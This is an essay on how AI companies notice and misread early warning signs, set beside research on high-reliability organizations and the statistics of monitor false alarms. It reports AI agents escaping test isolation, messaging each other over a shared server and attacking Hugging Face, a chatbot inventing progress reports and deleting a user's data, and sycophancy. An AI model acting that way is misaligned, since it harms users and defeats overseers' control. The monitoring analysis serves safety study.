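In August 2025 users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It found three bugs in the systems that deliver Claude's answers and nothing wrong with the models themselves.

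The numbers in *A postmortem of three recent issues* make the early confusion understandable. The first bug appeared on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Two more bugs followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29 Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic among its servers, which increased the number of affected requests. By August 31 the share for Sonnet 4 had reached 16%. The first fixes went out between September 2 and 4, and the last by September 18.

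The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause, as InfoQ (2025) reports. Anyone expecting one fault would have seen contradictory complaints and might naturally have concluded that they were noise. Testing whether several faults were active at once would have meant sorting the complaints by date, model and platform and looking for clusters. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, and its privacy rules made the reports harder to investigate, according to passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Afterwards the company promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on its live service, and better tools for investigating complaints.

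Much the same thing happened again the following spring. In March 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become worse. Executives first put this down to changes that the company had already announced, including one meant to make the tool respond faster, Fortune (2026) reports. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

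- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to shorten waiting times.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
- On April 16 it told the model to keep its answers short, which hurt the quality of its code.

The executives' first explanation was partly right. Reducing the reasoning had made the tool seem less intelligent to users, but it did not explain the forgetfulness. Anthropic again reports that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool initially reproduced the faults. Two unrelated internal experiments had made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will test every change to the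 tool's standing instructions on each model. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

The recurrence suggests that the 2025 reforms were too narrow. Anthropic had become better at finding faults in how it served its models, but the new faults came from changes to a product built on those models.

### How clear the signs were at the time

Staying open to other explanations would have required different work in each case. OpenAI's responders in June 2026 had an accurate description of what the agents were doing, but needed someone who understood model behavior to judge how important it was. The GPT-4o testers felt that something was wrong but had not described what, so OpenAI could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them and built a quick test from those. Anthropic had many conflicting descriptions and had to stop looking for a single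 cause of everything they described.

All three accounts benefit from hindsight. OpenAI concedes that, in retrospect, some of the signs in its 2026 report could have prompted an earlier response. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), US Senator Josh Hawley called the company's failure to take more drastic action "reckless". Anyone judging between these two views would want to know how many similar signs staff saw that came to nothing.

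OpenAI may have seen many odd signs while developing GPT-4o. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release. OpenAI does not disclose how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, managers could learn very little from their unease in April 2025, and the more serious mistake was not having a test for sycophancy.

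OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved before. California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI officials had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). One employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while", according to the think tank CNAS (2026). OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab faces the problem (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A long run of such incidents makes it easier to understand why one more did not alarm the on-call staff. But frequent incidents can still be serious, and these gave the company a reason to look for a pattern.

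The public record is also skewed toward failures. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's earlier lapses only because the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. If staff elsewhere dismissed similar signs and nothing happened, or stopped a test in time, few outsiders would hear of it. We therefore cannot use these three cases, which were chosen because they went wrong, to estimate how often an early sign leads to harm.

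Even allowing for hindsight, some of these decisions are much easier to excuse than others. Anthropic's delay is easy to forgive, because in early August 2025 it had only scattered complaints about a fault that affected fewer than one in a hundred requests to one model. OpenAI's decision on June 27 is much harder to defend. The responders already knew that agents in a supposedly isolated test were exchanging messages and using a server to reach further into the network. That was enough to show that the isolation had failed, whether or not they could foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

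*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. If that is accurate, the failure came partly from executives putting the schedule ahead of a concern they had heard, and not only from misreading the signs.

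## How far the practice carries over to machine learning

Differences in staff experience are one of several reasons to doubt that a habit from nuclear plants and aircraft carriers will help an AI company. An operator at Diablo Canyon works with the same reactor for years, but the staff who answered OpenAI's alert on June 27 were dealing with an unreleased model that few people had experience running.

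### Slow feedback and a changing object

In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a LessWrong post based on about ten hours of reading, Arnold (2022) points out that power plants, control towers, aircraft carriers and hospitals each repeat roughly the same task over and over. A mistake there is likely to cause an accident soon. AI researchers keep changing the system they study, and they may not discover a fault until long after they trained it in. Arnold suspected that designing new aircraft, which mostly seems to work, is more like AI research than flying them is, but didn't know where to find studies of design.

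HRO researchers' own descriptions make the gap look wider. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes two of them as writing that HROs operate with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". It contrasts this with the space shuttle, which NASA flew with more than 3,000 safety waivers in force. After two decades, NASA still didn't fully understand why the shuttle's tank shed foam. An AI company is far more like the shuttle program than like a control tower. The Columbia accident shows what can happen when such an organization lacks reluctance to simplify, but the successes in the HRO literature mostly come from organizations whose people understood their machines.

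AI companies can rerun a test with details changed, an advantage NASA lacked. Google DeepMind could run each version of its shutdown test 1,000 times, while NASA could not repeat Columbia's launch with the foam hitting a different panel. If somebody has kept the model and the exact setup, researchers can therefore check a particular explanation very quickly, though finding out whether the model is safe in general is still slow.

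Arnold guessed that tracking failures, auditing current practice, learning quickly and refusing to oversimplify would all transfer. Arnold thought deference to expertise would be harder to carry over, because the people who know most about building a model may not think like security or alignment specialists. Arnold most doubted the advice to focus on operations and respond well in the moment, writing that if an AI company needed to do that, something had already gone wrong. That judgment now seems dated, because by 2026 OpenAI had on-call responders and a 30-minute limit for clearing severe alerts, so at least part of the company does the kind of work that HRO researchers studied.

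### What happened when hospitals tried it

The Berkeley researchers picked organizations that had good records. Arnold noticed that *Managing the Unexpected* recommends many changes to an organization's culture without reporting that anyone had tried them and succeeded. Dulac and colleagues question whether the records were good. Roberts had counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not, but they object that almost any hazardous business still in operation would meet that standard, and that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

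The closest thing to a trial comes from hospitals, many of which have adopted the five principles as a program. The most striking result is from Genesis Health System in the United States. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) describes a steady drop in serious safety events there over nine years, eventually to zero. These events are departures from standard care that reach a patient and do more than minor harm. The program had seven elements, including safety coaches, short team meetings about safety and awards for "good catches".

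Arnold doubted the zero ("roll to disbelieve"). "Standard of care" is vague, so a hospital that badly wants a low count can get one by changing what it counts. The figure also depended on staff reporting events and on risk specialists choosing which reports to pass on for investigation. Cropper and three of the four co-authors worked for Genesis.

In 2019, the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, a research unit of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reviewed results from seven health care organizations. Among the four with the fullest high-reliability programs, serious events fell by 55% in one and 83% in another after two years, by 67% in a third after four years, and by 100% in the fourth after nine. None of the seven studies had a concurrent control group, so electronic medical records or better treatment could explain some of the improvement. All four organizations had hired the same consulting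 firm. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. They also reported that one children's hospital increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its budget for the work from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

A better-designed study has since appeared. It is the only one of the eleven studies reviewed in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) that compared facilities with and without an HRO program. It covered 18 VA facilities with the program and 121 without. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events, but the two groups did not differ significantly in serious events. Less serious harm rose slightly at the 18 and fell at the others, perhaps because staff at the 18 had become better at noticing and reporting it. Serious events are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

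Morales and colleagues nevertheless conclude that HRO programs reduce harm. Part of their case is weak, since they credit one veterans' hospital with fewer serious events when their own table shows no change there. Better support comes from a study of 32 children's hospitals, where the rate of serious events fell by 32% in three years, though again without a comparison group. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 children's hospitals and found no link between a hospital's overall HRO score and serious harm, but they did find less harm where the safety-culture part of the score was high.

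The best-supported effect, then, is that people report more. More reporting would help an AI company notice problems, but the mistakes on Columbia and at OpenAI in June 2026 came after people had noticed the problems. No study in either review separates the effect of reluctance to simplify from that of the rest of the program. A company that adopts these methods should also expect its incident count to rise at first, so the raw count is a poor measure of success.

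### Whether accidents are unavoidable

A more basic problem is that, according to Perrow's theory, no habit of interpretation can prevent certain accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Backup devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

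La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, replied that some organizations run this sort of technology far more reliably than theory predicts. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reproduces Roberts's list of how they do it. The organizations dealt with complexity through constant training, separate job functions and direct sources of information, and with tight coupling through redundancy, layers of authority and bargaining.

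The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered it plausible that, as HRO researchers believe, good organization can make up for "well-known human frailties" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the dispute). But he found a long series of alarming near misses, and he shared Perrow's worry that redundancy can make a system less safe. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that one side can cite these near misses as proof of luck and the other as proof of sound defenses. The same ambiguity arises whenever a monitor stops an AI agent at the last moment. To tell luck from sound defenses, investigators have to ask what else would have stopped the agent if the monitor had not.

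Leveson and colleagues think both sides misjudged the systems they argued about. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay planes or divert them. The safety of such systems so does not refute Perrow. But his own classification also fits the accident record poorly, since mining ranks fairly low on his chart of complexity and coupling but has always been dangerous, while nobody has ever accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon. Perrow admitted that he may have partly inferred an industry's complexity from its accident rate.

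For AI companies, the useful part of this critique is that engineers choose how tightly coupled a system is. OpenAI's agents built their message board on a server they shared. Separate servers would have removed that channel whether or not anyone interpreted the messages correctly. Redundancy also helps less when parts can fail together. In the space shuttle Challenger's booster joint, the failure of the first seal led to the failure of its backup. If a company monitors a model with another copy of it, both may have the same blind spot, which is a reason to follow Dietterich's advice and use different models.

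Better design doesn't make interpretation unnecessary, because designers also miss things. But careful interpretation needs time, and tight coupling leaves less time for it. There was enough in the two main cases. NASA had sixteen days, and two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alert and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. La Porte later warned that the traits he and his colleagues had found might be necessary for reliability but not sufficient.

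### Ten thousand false alarms

The crew of an aircraft carrier can walk the deck looking for loose bolts, but an AI company may have millions of transcripts to check. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 transcripts, of which only 19 would contain a real problem.

- Real problems caught: 0.95 × 20 = 19
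- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000
- Reading time at 30 minutes per alert: 10,019 × 0.5 ≈ 5,000 hours

The monitor correctly classifies 99% of the harmless transcripts, but there are so many of them that only about one alert in 527 is real. Reading all the alerts would keep two or three people busy for a year.

The South Wales Police had an easier version of this problem. Dietterich cites figures showing that about 9% of their face-recognition alerts were correct, compared with 0.2% in the invented example. He explains that a system needs a low threshold to catch nearly all wanted people, and that a low threshold produces many false alarms. Besides human checks, he suggests looking for patterns in the alarms.

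Looking for patterns can save a lot of work. Suppose that software sorts the 10,019 alerts into 200 groups of similar cases, and reviewers read three transcripts at random from each. They now read 600 transcripts in 300 hours. Whether they find the real problem depends on how the software has sorted it:

| Where the 19 real alerts end up | Chance that reviewers read at least one |
|---|---|
| All in one group of 50 | 77% |
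| One in each of 19 groups of 50 | 69% |
| All in one group of 2,000 | 3% |

In the second case they will probably read only one of the 19, and it will look like an isolated oddity. In the third, the familiar failure takes a new form, because a large group with a name like "test artifacts" includes the real problem and three harmless examples make the name look right. Reviewers can improve their odds by spreading the same 600 readings in proportion to group size. They would then read about 120 transcripts from the group of 2,000, and their chance of finding one that shows the real problem would rise from 3% to about 70%.

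### Using models to sort the alerts

OpenAI has tried giving much of this work to AI. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that a user has become more upset or discouraged. The models then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the diagnoses into themes. Conversations in which users' moods worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

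In one example, ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request with an Excel macro that deleted whole rows of the user's data. In another, it told a user that it was working in the background, which it could not do, and made up progress reports. To check the method, OpenAI compared the themes for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The method reproduced known differences between the models without any hint of what to look for. Newer models were also better judges than older ones. These results are encouraging, but recovering known differences is weaker evidence that the method will find unknown ones.

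The starting signal can miss bad behavior that pleases people. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, for example, would often have improved a user's mood. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no user, so this kind of search would have had nothing to detect. One of Sheahan's own examples was caught by luck, when the judge flagged a possible scam because the message the user wanted rewritten, a plea for money, sounded distressed.

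Automated sorting can reintroduce simplification. Someone who reads only the names of the groups is much like the NASA managers who heard "in-family". Sheahan's method helps because the models describe what went wrong in each conversation before they put it in a group. Software can also re-sort the same alerts by a different feature, such as the tool an agent used or the stage of training, with little effort. NASA could not easily have done that with two decades of foam reports. To benefit, a company has to keep the original transcripts, re-sort them regularly and have people read the cases that fit no group.

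### Competition

People are also more willing to question a convenient explanation when they have little to lose if it turns out to be wrong. Dulac and colleagues observe that safety was the only goal, or the main one, for most of the organizations HRO researchers studied. An aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival, so even before looking at the evidence, its staff have a reason to favor an explanation that lets the release go ahead.

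*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of organizations that explained bad news away. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. More viewpoints would not have helped the bank much, because its staff already had the right answer.

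Kroll and colleagues therefore warn against treating a safety culture as something to install, "like an operating system". They are particularly skeptical of official dissenters. In experiments, people who play devil's advocate have little effect when the rest of the group regards the dissent as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. They think it matters even more that the organization has agreed beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is such an agreement, and its value will depend on whether managers still follow it when a release is late.

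Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI development but say the comparison with earlier disasters has limits. Engineers could measure the erosion of a shuttle's seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's strange output is an anomaly at all. They reasonably think this makes the danger greater, but it also makes their advice harder to follow, since a company can't investigate every anomaly if it can't say what counts as one. They acknowledge that AI developers talk about these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, but doubt that awareness is enough. They propose checking whether companies change their safety policies after new safety findings, which would suggest they are learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest their standards are slipping.

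### Which practices transfer

Some practices need almost no change. Investigators can write down two or more explanations and what each predicts. At an AI company, they can often test these explanations sooner than engineers elsewhere could. Staff can report near misses, and managers can split a broad category when its cases differ in seriousness. Teams can also decide in advance which mistakes would be worst, which gives reviewers a reason to read some groups of alerts much more closely than others.

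Other parts of the practice need adapting. Instead of examining every anomaly closely, reviewers have to sample them and put more effort into those that could do more harm. Adversarial reviewers need the power to delay something. A mixed group of reviewers can include AI models, but several copies of one model do not count as several viewpoints. Managers who defer to experts have to ask what each person is an expert in, which NASA's managers neglected to do with their tile specialist.

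HROs relied on two conditions that AI companies don't really have yet. The first is a stable technology that its operators understand almost completely. When an AI company builds a new model, some of what it learned about the last one no longer applies. The second is the freedom to stop. A carrier's captain can wave off a landing and let the pilot try again a few minutes later without giving a rival navy an advantage, but a delay at an AI company may help its competitors.
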